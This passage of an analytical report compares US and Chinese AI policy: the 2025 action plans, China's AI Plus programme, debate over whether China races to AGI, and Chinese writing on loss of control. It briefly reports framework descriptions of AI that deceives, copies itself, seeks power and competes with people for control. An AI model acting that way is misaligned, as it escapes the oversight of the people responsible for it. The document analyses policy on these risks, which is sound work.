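| Who are the rivals and partners? | "Adversaries," and countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" | "All parties," especially developing countries; no named rival |
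| Which risks does it name? | Cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, foreign backdoors, deepfakes | Misuse, biased algorithms, threats to privacy and data security |
| What should the state do? | Clear the way for "private-sector-led innovation" | Make public bodies "leaders and pacesetters" in using AI |
| Why support open models? | They have "geostrategic value" and help startups and researchers | They lower barriers to innovation and make AI more accessible |
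| Who should set standards? | Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set them, so America must have it | International standards bodies, with a strong role for industry |
| What are international bodies for? | Promoting innovation and American values, and countering "authoritarian influence" | Rule-making and aid, with the UN as the "main channel" |

Word counts make the contrast look even sharper. "Race" occurs nine times in the American plan, including the title and an opening quotation from Trump, and never in the Chinese one. The Chinese plan is only a few pages long but uses "development" 24 times and "cooperation" ten times. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the three pillars of the American plan without the introduction. In that text, "adversary" or "adversaries" occurs 14 times, and "cooperation" appears only in the name of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation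 and Development.

These counts show more about how each government wanted to present its plan than about the measures in it. Eight of the American plan's nine uses of the noun "race" are in the title, Trump's quotation and the introduction, and the only one in the pillars is in a passage about the electric grid. Removing the word would not change the agencies' tasks. Many of those tasks, such as retraining workers or speeding up permits, would make sense even if the United States had no rival, though the export controls would not.

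Both plans also mention the rival country less than one might expect. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* finds only three substantive references to China in the American plan. The Chinese plan names neither the United States nor China, but it calls on governments to "reduce and remove technology barriers," which would almost certainly have reminded readers in July 2025 of American chip controls. Just Security likewise links China's language of cooperation to its opposition to those controls.

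The two plans disagree most clearly about the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency that sets technical standards. China's plan lists it first among the bodies that should develop common AI standards. The American plan lists it among organizations whose work on AI, according to the plan, has too often led to burdensome regulation or been influenced by Chinese companies promoting standards for facial recognition. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* notes that the American plan hardly mentions "governance" except when discussing how to counter China in such bodies. Chinese diplomats who propose a UN process for AI are therefore proposing an approach that the White House has already criticized.

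### Safety under other names

The American plan's safety measures are more specific than the Chinese plan's, although the word "safety" occurs 11 times in the Chinese plan and only once in the American pillars, in the phrase "safety-critical." The White House wrote that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a research program on interpretability, control and robustness. The House committee's briefing explains that "control" means keeping AI systems under human control, so the plan includes work on loss of control without using that term.

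The plan also assigns the testing of frontier models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI would check whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's commerce secretary renamed it in June 2025. The Trump administration probably dropped the word "safety" to distance itself from Biden while keeping some of the same work.

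China's tenth point covers risk assessment, tiered management, emergency response and tools for tracing misuse. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* called these safety proposals detailed but found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. Just Security rightly considered them vague compared with the American ones. The Chinese text recommends "timely risk assessment" without specifying which risks or who should assess them. Such vagueness is normal in a diplomatic document, though, and is little evidence of what Chinese regulators do at home.

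Neither plan mentions AGI or superintelligence or includes any measure to limit how capable AI becomes. The American plan mainly treats unpredictable AI as an obstacle to using it in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The Chinese plan calls for AI to be safe and controllable while it spreads as fast as possible.

### What both governments wanted

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* contains a good deal of the development framing that Chinese officials use. It argues that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI is often "limited and slow adoption," especially in large organizations, rather than the technology itself. The short web version adds that growth and jobs come from the uses of technology.

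Just Security argues that the two strategies are converging. Both governments want AI used throughout the economy, promote exports and open models, and treat safety as a legitimate but secondary concern. The evidence for convergence on adoption and exports is strong. Just Security also infers that both governments believe they can gain an advantage first and manage the risks later, which is harder to establish from these texts. China's plan describes what many countries should do together, so it cannot show how Beijing ranks safety against growth in its own budget. The State Council's domestic AI Plus program, released a month later, is a better counterpart to the American plan for that comparison.

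Both governments also wanted influence over the rules that other countries adopt. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Kenton Thibaut writes that China promotes its technology through diplomacy, offering packages such as Huawei's "AI in a Box," often with financing and training. By contrast, she writes, the American plan mostly treats partners as customers or as obstacles to be brought into line. Her colleague Graham Brookie says that Beijing's ultimate aim is to replace the current international order with one based on state control. The text of the Chinese plan alone cannot prove that. It makes respect for sovereignty a principle, but it also ends by supporting bodies in which companies and researchers take part alongside governments.

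The difference in audience matters most for political control of AI. The White House proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. It also wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party "talking points." China's plan contains nothing comparable, even though Chinese authorities, as Just Security notes, vet models before release and force them to refuse questions on subjects such as Tiananmen. Reading only the two plans could therefore give the false impression that only Americans want to control what AI says. China had little reason to mention its censorship in a document meant to attract foreign partners.

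The plans left some room for joint work. Mark Scott, also writing for the Atlantic Council, suggested sharing public health datasets and exchanging experience in upgrading power grids, but stressed that this only "could" happen. These modest projects would not affect how fast frontier models improve.

### What had happened by late 2026

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, compared the American plan with public records up to August 27, 2026. It judged seven of the 103 recommendations complete and 54 partly carried out. It found work in progress on nine and could not verify any on the other 33. The center called this significant progress. That is generous, because most of the evidence consists of guidance, calls for proposals and new programs, and it counted a recommendation as complete once an agency had produced the required administrative output.

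Agencies did best at tasks they could do on their own. CAISI published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. Federal buyers got tools for purchasing AI. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although the plan had promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones.

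Construction went more slowly. The Energy Department chose four federal sites for data centers, but the auditors found no finished data center and no new electricity supply that they could credit to the plan. The Commerce Department received 78 applications for its export program but had not publicly named any priority packages. The plan also made little visible progress on biosecurity, one of the measures most relevant to catastrophe. The White House wanted to enforce screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus, but the auditors found no new government-wide system for doing so.

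By then the White House's handling of AI security had also veered from the plan, Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*. In June 2026, for example, the government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most powerful model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The 2025 plan was about selling American AI to the world. Restricting an American model because of what it could do is better evidence of concern about dangerous AI than anything in the plan's wording.

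China's plan would be hard to audit in the same way, because it assigns no tasks. The fullest account of its results is *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao 2026), from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai who support the policy. It reports that two UN bodies the plan endorsed are now operating: a scientific panel of 40 experts and a dialogue on AI governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The UN General Assembly created both, so China can claim only part of the credit. It also counts as a result the spread of Chinese open models, such as Alibaba's Qwen series, which had more than a billion downloads by February 2026. But Alibaba was releasing open models before the plan and had commercial reasons to continue.

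Aid projects are easier to connect to Beijing's promises. China introduced Mazu, an AI early-warning system for storms and other hazards, at the same conference as the plan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025). By Yao's count, Mazu was in place in seven countries by April 2026, and more than 40 had access to it online. In July, Xi Jinping promised to extend it to 30 countries over five years and to offer developing countries 5,000 training places, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026). An early training workshop, held in Shanghai in October 2025, had 38 participants from 21 countries.

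The new body in Caixin's headline is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed when the 2025 plan came out. Thome (2026) cautioned in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* that little was known about it. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's state planning agency and other departments also issued a follow-up plan that month, with eight areas that include data, computing power and open-source software. This plan probably has more influence inside China than the 2025 plan did, because ministries issued it.

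The safety proposals had advanced least. China's 2025 plan recommended open platforms where countries could share good safety practices. A year later China launched a security initiative. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance at Fudan describes it in almost the same words as the plan, again as something for countries to establish.

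## China's "AI Plus" programme and the claim that China is not racing to AGI

People who doubt that Beijing is racing to AGI usually point to AI Plus, China's main domestic program for spreading AI through the economy. The name comes from the government's 2024 work report, and in late 2025 Party leaders included the program in their recommendations for the next five-year plan, according to Xinhua (2025). The fullest text is the State Council's directive of August 2025. It instructs Chinese officials on domestic policy, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants from AI than the global action plan of July 2025.

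### What the State Council ordered

The directive covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council asks for AI in crop breeding, medical diagnosis, workplace safety inspections and government paperwork. It also wants virtual teachers, smart home devices and apps that offer companionship. It tells officials to assess the risk AI poses to jobs and to steer support toward areas likely to create new ones.

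The second half of the directive sets out how the government is to support AI, including through its budget, purchasing and long-term investment funds. The government is also to set up pilot sites where companies can develop AI products, improve the supply of data, and connect the country's computing centers so that firms can rent capacity cheaply. Universities may give students course credit for work on open-source software. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinates the program, and each region adapts it to local conditions.

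The directive does not mention AGI or set any goal for how capable models should become, but its drafters asked for frontier research, including new model architectures, more efficient training and breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Its section on science opens with AI that speeds up major discoveries. A lab working toward AGI could apply for much of the same support as a lab building tools for factories.

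### What is supposed to reach 70 percent

The best-known numbers in AI Plus are 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but secondary sources disagree about what they measure. In the Chinese original, the percentages apply to "applications such as new-generation smart terminals and AI agents." An AI agent is software that carries out tasks on its own. Smart terminals are devices, and the State Council's examples elsewhere in the directive are connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots and wearables.

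CSET's English translation omits the words for "and other applications" and mentions only terminals and agents. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025) does the same. *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, mentions only "smart terminals." A summary by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, comes closest to the original with "AI applications such as intelligent terminals and agents."

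Some American accounts describe a much more ambitious target. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China's 14th Five-Year Plan aims to put AI into 70 percent of key sectors by 2027, 90 percent by 2030 and all of them by 2035. The 2027 and 2030 figures come from the 2025 directive, which applies them to devices and software and gives no percentage for 2035. Putting AI into 70 percent of key sectors would transform the economy, while a target that counts AI phones could be partly met as people replace their old ones.

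Even in the original Chinese, the State Council does not specify whether the percentage is a share of people, households, companies or devices, so an official could probably report success by choosing a convenient measure. The numbers show that the leadership wants fast adoption, but they are a poor way to judge how much adoption takes place.

The current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, does not repeat the earlier adoption targets. The Chinese text directs officials to carry out AI Plus in full, but neither the main objectives nor the AI chapters include an adoption rate. The main objectives do include numerical targets in other areas, such as growth of at least 7 percent a year in research spending, urban unemployment below 5.5 percent and forest cover of 25.8 percent. The planners may have left out AI adoption because it is hard to measure, or because the State Council had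 already set a target. The AI chapters do not withdraw the earlier targets.

The omission does not mean AI has become less important to Beijing. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the previous plan.

### How the goal reaches cities and companies

Chongqing, a very large city in southwestern China, is an example of how local governments adopt central targets. In December 2025 the city government set goals of more than 70 percent by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and more than 80 percent by 2027. Its AI plan of July 2026 repeats the national goal of 90 percent by 2030 and adds a local goal of core AI industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. The city's officials copied the phrase about terminals and agents almost word for word.

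Ministries have turned the directive into programs for their own sectors. CSET's *“AI + Education” Action Plan* (2026) cites it as a basis for education policy, and energy officials issued their own version, available as CSET's *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025). The manufacturing plan has goals that an outsider could check more easily than the 70 percent target. CSET's full translation of the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* includes a promise to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and a goal of having three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing.

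Chinese companies respond mostly to financial incentives. Charles Sun of Yale, writing for DigiChina, argues that the state makes it cheapest for firms to do what it wants, rather than ordering them to build particular models. The Finance Ministry has proposed treating domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when agencies compare bids. Energy subsidies have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. The AI company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) adapted its models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the five-year plan was final, because large public-sector contracts had come to require it in practice.

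Local enthusiasm also wastes money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the same forum that local governments rushed to build data centers to meet targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. The new plan calls for "orderly" construction, which she interprets as Beijing taking back control of where data centers go. AI Plus could lead to similar waste, since mayors who have promised 80 percent adoption have a reason to buy AI even where it isn't needed.

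### The case that China wants adoption more than AGI

*China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) argued early and plainly that Chinese leaders care more about adoption than AGI. Its main evidence was an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. According to the official account, Xi Jinping asked for deep integration of AI with industry. State television called for an "application-oriented" approach in its headline. Rinehart also cited reports from the annual sessions of China's legislature that some delegates supported an AGI moonshot in 2023, but that most in 2024 considered AGI a distant goal with little relevance to China's economic problems.

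Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers consider today's AI methods a promising step toward AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They also thought it unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI at all. In their account, Beijing promotes AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

Several prominent Chinese figures agree in public. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian cites Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy and thinks that getting AI to everyone matters more for China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, contrasts China's practical problems with an American interest in philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence. Huawei sells the equipment that other companies need to deploy AI, so Ren has a commercial reason to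 emphasize deployment.

The five-year plan mostly supports this argument. It mentions AGI only in half a sentence, which encourages researchers to explore paths toward it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Xinhua's English report on the draft, *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), also used the term "artificial general intelligence".

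In the DigiChina forum, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the plan's ambiguous Chinese term as "general-purpose AI." Qian replies that the plan lists general-purpose models separately in the next sentence, so the drafters probably meant something more by the term. Qian has the better argument about the meaning, but Costigan makes a stronger point about AGI's priority when she notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets the agenda for a single year, does not mention it.

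Beijing's chip policy supports the adoption thesis more strongly than any of this wording does. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington relaxed its limits on sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing restricted imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. Leaders who expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought the first country to reach it would dominate, would probably have bought every chip they could get.

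### Whether China is ahead in adoption

The available data do not settle whether Chinese people and companies use AI more than their American counterparts, as one might expect if Beijing's strategy is adoption. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* compares three sets of figures: one from the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, one from the consultancy McKinsey and one from Microsoft.

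| Source | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organizations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | AI use among those surveyed, for "Greater China" and North America | 56% | 57% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each study counted. An organization can count as "using" generative AI whether one team is trying a chatbot or the whole company depends on it. When SAS asked about full implementation, American organizations were slightly ahead. McKinsey found almost the same overall rate of use in Greater China and North America, but 25 percent of respondents in Greater China used AI regularly for work, against 15 percent in North America. North Americans were more likely to use it both at work and privately.

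Microsoft counted individuals. The share who use AI is much higher in the United States, but China has more users because its population is larger. CSIS calculates that the American rate amounts to about 58 million people, compared with 150 million in China. The rate matters more for the average worker's productivity, while the number of users matters more to a company that wants customers and data.

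None of the three studies measured what the State Council's target covers. Their figures are also old for a technology that has spread this quickly. The most recent, from Microsoft, date from late 2025. For 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) reports expert opinion that China is ahead in consumer AI apps.

China's lead is clearer in factories. According to CSIS, China had about 2,027,000 industrial robots at work in 2024, more than five times the American total of 394,000. Many industrial robots do simple repetitive work, so the count is a better measure of how many machines could use AI than of how many already do. Froman cites an estimate by China's industry ministry that more than 60 percent of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI by the end of 2025, but that could include very limited uses.

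The United States is ahead in cloud computing, which companies need in order to use large AI models cheaply. Schaefer cites figures from a Chinese state think tank that put cloud use at about 28 percent in China and 60 percent in the United States. Many Chinese agencies and state companies run their own small data centers, which compete for the same scarce chips.

CSIS concludes that it is unclear whether China has any advantage in AI adoption. That weakens the claim that China is winning a different race, but it is little evidence of whether China wants to win that race. Beijing may be pushing adoption so hard because it thinks Chinese companies are behind. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati warns that China's enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee success.

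### What Chinese labs say they want

The heads of leading Chinese AI companies often talk about AGI. High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, telling an interviewer in 2024, "Our destination is AGI." Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, said his company existed to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, spoke publicly about superintelligence in 2025. Qian summarizes Wu as arguing that AI will learn from the physical world, improve its own training and design, and eventually surpass what it learned from people.

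These statements deserve the same suspicion as Sam Altman's. Zhang gave one of his interviews about AGI shortly before Zhipu went public, and a bold mission helps attract investors and engineers. But the statements rule out the simplest version of the adoption thesis, that nobody important in China is trying to build AGI.

State money also supports this work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated lab, predicted that in 2026 "world models" would become the main path to AGI. These are AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change when they act. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has the goal in its name. Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI in 2023, though it used the ambiguous Chinese term and included ordinary uses such as medicine and city management. Chongqing's plan for 2026 to 2030 opens with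 goals for technology, computing power, applications and industry, none of which mention AGI.

### AGI with a body

Some Chinese researchers also mean something different by AGI. Leading American labs increasingly expect to reach AGI through software, by using AI to automate AI research. Qian finds that many Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence needs a body, or at least long experience of the physical world. Zhang Peng describes a brain that gets hands and feet, acts, observes the results and changes its own model in response.

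Zhang Bo, a pioneer of Chinese AI at Tsinghua University, expects AI to develop in three stages. Language models first interact with people, then agents act in virtual environments, and finally machines with bodies learn from the physical world. A government could fund the robots in that last stage for ordinary economic reasons. Qian thinks Chinese officials who support robotics probably have the country's low birth rate and shrinking workforce in mind.

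Chinese opinion varies widely. An article in American Affairs describes the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu as pursuing AGI by making language models larger, much as American labs do. That description of Zhipu fits poorly with Zhang Peng's talk of hands and feet, though a company can pursue both. DeepSeek has shown no clear interest in robots, and Qian reports that it has bet internally on mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and other kinds of data.

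China's leaders heard the scientists' view from Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and the outside expert who briefed the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense, act on and adapt to its physical and social surroundings. Rinehart cited the same session as evidence that Xi wanted applications instead of AGI. The two accounts can both be accurate, because someone who thinks AGI will come from using AI in factories and robots can pursue applications and AGI together. However, one briefing does not show that Xi agreed with Zheng.

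Chip shortages make China's stated ambitions harder to interpret. Chinese labs have much less computing power than American ones, partly because of American export controls. If computing power decides who reaches AGI, China is likely to lose. Chinese researchers therefore have a reason to favor theories in which robots, factories and real-world data matter more, since China has plenty of those. Qian thinks the shortage, the state's interest in deployment and sincere belief have grown together, and it would be hard to separate them from outside. China's modest goals could become more ambitious if the shortage eased.

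### Not racing, several races, or a quiet race

Much of the disagreement comes from treating China as a single actor. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a skeptic, usefully separates the questions of whether policymakers are committed to AGI, whether labs think it is near, and whether investors are paying for it.

The claim that China is not racing to AGI is well supported as a description of its leadership, but much weaker as a description of its companies. Beijing has published no deadline for AGI, has shown no sign of a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and has turned away some American chips. But in June 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that Chinese companies were pushing further into very large models. Three big firms from other parts of the technology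 industry have also started building their own models, which The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash doing the same.

Brookings argues that China is running several races, in efficiency, adoption and physical products. Chinese labs get more out of each chip, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely so that the model needs less memory and can run on smaller machines. They give models away to win users, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on the platform Hugging Face. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have released a phone whose AI assistant can operate apps by itself.

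This answer fits the official language well. The AI chapters of the five-year plan call for officials to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's use in industry. Chorzempa found other military metaphors in the plan, along with a reference to "fierce international competition." Beijing therefore uses competitive language about AI, but it describes the prize as industrial strength. The answer is hard to prove wrong, though, because almost any activity can count as one more race.

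The argument that China is quietly racing to AGI relies on what its labs do. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published research in September 2025 on a system that feeds records of its own work back into training. The system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Qian argues that an American lab would see both as early steps toward AI that improves itself, yet neither the institute nor MiniMax described its work that way. The institute linked its research to AI Plus's adoption targets.

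Qian does not accuse the labs of hiding anything. Automating programming saves money whatever a company believes about AGI, and a lab that wants state support has good reason to use the state's vocabulary. A 2026 article in The Wire China argues more bluntly that the strong models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shocked only those who had mistaken Beijing's interest in deployment for a lack of interest in the frontier. The models are evidence that Chinese labs can compete near the frontier, but not of why they do, since a company that wants to sell AI to factories also needs a good model.

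More strong models or speeches about AGI would be weak evidence of whether China is racing to AGI. How it uses its scarce computing power would be better evidence. If Beijing concentrated its best chips in one or two labs for training, or let those labs run very large experiments with no product planned, that would be good evidence of a race. Spreading the chips among many companies that serve customers would favor one of the other answers. The five-year plan calls for studying whether to build ultra-large computing clusters. If China builds them, who gets to use them would be useful evidence too.

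Secrecy would be another sign that China is racing to AGI. Chinese labs still publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be unusual in a secret race. A lab that kept its strongest model for internal research would look more like it was racing to AGI, although it might only want to charge for access. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the plan stops companies such as Alibaba from keeping their models closed.

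A third test would be how Beijing behaves if chips become plentiful. If it kept favoring applications, its current priorities would look like a real preference, but if large training projects followed quickly, the chip shortage would explain much of its current focus on applications.

Whether China is racing to AGI affects how much it would give up in a slowdown. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals could accept a limit on the most capable future models without giving up much, provided that the limit left existing uses alone. Companies competing on products would resist if the limit stopped them from catching up with American models. If labs are already automating their own research under other names, an agreement that relied on the labs' descriptions of their work would miss it, and inspectors would need to see how the labs use their computers.

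## Loss of control and catastrophic risk in Chinese official and expert writing

Chinese officials have written about the danger of AI escaping human control since at least 2024, and Xi Jinping has now raised it in public. It is less clear what they mean by control, or whether their warnings require Chinese companies to do anything.

### What Xi has said

At the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI, Xi asked for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). In January 2026 he brought up loss of control at another Politburo session, this one on future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that his speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026 was the first known time he applied the phrase to AI specifically.

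Most of that speech was about spreading AI. Xi made four main points, and security came second, after open innovation. He said AI must stay "always under human control" and asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the same passage he named abuse and malicious use as dangers and objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI. He was almost certainly referring to American controls. Near the end, in the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), he called for measures to "forestall loss of control." He gave no agency a task or a deadline, though a speech to foreign guests would rarely do so.

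In the Chinese original, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), Xi connected this danger to speed more directly, saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against losing control of it. He took rapid progress for granted and wanted safeguards to keep up with it, rather than proposing a slowdown, though a similar fear may lie behind both remedies.

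Specialists disagree about how much the speech reveals. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but real change. She writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, and that they treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match what people want from it. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal had published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power.

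Arcesati finds a possible clue in Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks," since "inherent" might refer to flaws in how developers design models. The clue is weak, because Chinese standards writers already used both words as categories. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that their scheme lists a self-aware AI beyond human control, along with unemployment, among the secondary, or "derivative," risks.

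### What "security" and "controllable" mean in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security." It can describe a model that behaves reliably, a network that resists hackers, or a state that faces no threat to its rule. Translators render it as part of "cybersecurity" in the name of TC260, the committee that drafts many of China's AI standards, but as "safety" in the title of the committee's main AI document.

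*Kekong* ("controllable") is equally broad. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology over foreign products. Chinese experts often combine these meanings. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that TC260's framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. American writers would seldom mention social stability and human survival together.

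The official English version of Xi's speech shows how much a translator has to decide.

| Chinese text | Official English | Closer translation |
|---|---|---|
| 坚持发展和安全并重 | "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" | gives equal weight to development and security |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | safe (or secure), reliable and controllable |
| 确保安全可控 | "ensure that AI is secure and controllable" | ensure safety (or security) and controllability |
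| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | the more promptly we must improve measures against loss of control |

The most important difference is in the first row. Xi balanced security against development in Chinese, but the English version includes only the security half, which makes him sound more like a Western safety advocate. The omission probably wasn't meant to conceal anything, since a Foreign Ministry official used the full phrase in English a month later.

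CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a bilingual study from Tsinghua University, found no established definition of *shikong*, "loss of control," in Chinese writing on AI. It proposes that people have lost control when a system does not operate as they intended, or when they cannot effectively supervise and intervene in it. Read literally, the first condition would cover ordinary errors, such as a delivery robot going to the wrong address. Chinese drafters also use *shikong* when knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons escapes the authorities' control and reaches terrorists, which Americans would call misuse. Searching Chinese documents for the word could therefore overstate how often Chinese writers discuss AI that nobody can stop.

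### The safety frameworks

TC260 has published three nonbinding versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, one each September from 2024 to 2026. *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) presents itself as a way to carry out Xi's global AI initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and others. It lists self-aware AI, which it treats as an extreme possibility, alongside job losses, data centers' electricity use, and students losing their creativity by relying on AI.

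The second version, from 2025, describes the scenario in more detail. Its drafters wrote that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power, and then compete with people for control. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in the document. These include banned content, falling demand for workers, criminals who adapt open-weight models, and terrorists who learn from AI how to build weapons. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

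The drafters also proposed that people should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. Developers should install circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations, and leave sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. In the English text that CISS quotes, developers "will be required" to test regularly for potential loss of control, but the Chinese wording is only that developers conduct regular tests. Foreign readers of the English could easily mistake a recommendation for a legal duty.

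TC260 released the third version on September 14, 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gives the framework's guiding principle as strengthening awareness of risk and ensuring that AI is safe and controllable. Xi had opened his point on security in July with these exact words, so his language reached the technical drafters within two months.

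According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state radio report, the new version puts more emphasis on matching safeguards to the level of risk. Companies are to build safety into every stage from design to retirement. They would assess themselves, outside bodies would check the results, and regulators would do spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical center, admitted that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden flaws in open-source components, and weak model guardrails. Neither news account mentions loss of control, which suggests officials wanted the domestic public to hear mainly about ordinary safeguards.

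### Emergency plans and law

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Zhang and colleagues infer that Chinese authorities are seriously considering AI disasters as deadly as natural ones. They may be right, but the plan's list does not specify what kind of AI incident it means. TC260's emergency guide for generative AI, issued that September, covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and model tampering. It sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs.

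Zhang and colleagues propose extending this system with frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to act if a model becomes dangerous. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery. The policies would belong to the first two. In the preparation phase, a company would announce which dangerous capabilities it will test for, what result would trigger action and what it would then do. It would then run the tests at fixed intervals to provide early warning.

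The paper recommends that Chinese regulators make both the policies and the tests compulsory, and notes that California and New York have already passed laws requiring large developers to publish similar plans. Most of its authors work at Chinese universities. The paper describes catastrophic AI risk in terms that Chinese officials already use, though officials have not adopted the proposal.

China's binding rules deal mostly with the content AI produces for the public. Under the CAC's Interim Measures of August 2023, companies whose generative AI could influence public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that the models' output upholds core socialist values. A model that a lab used only for its own research would probably escape this review, even though such a model could be the first to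 automate AI research.

A 2025 national standard lists 31 categories of risk, including forbidden content, discrimination, unfair business practices and unreliable service. In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to include language on monitoring and assessing AI risks. Zhang and colleagues see these rules as a foundation to build on, but even they say the rules mainly target content and security problems, not catastrophes.

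TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI give forbidden content a higher priority than loss of control. They tell companies to treat "with caution" any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, as quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024). The requirements are more exact about forbidden content. A company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day.

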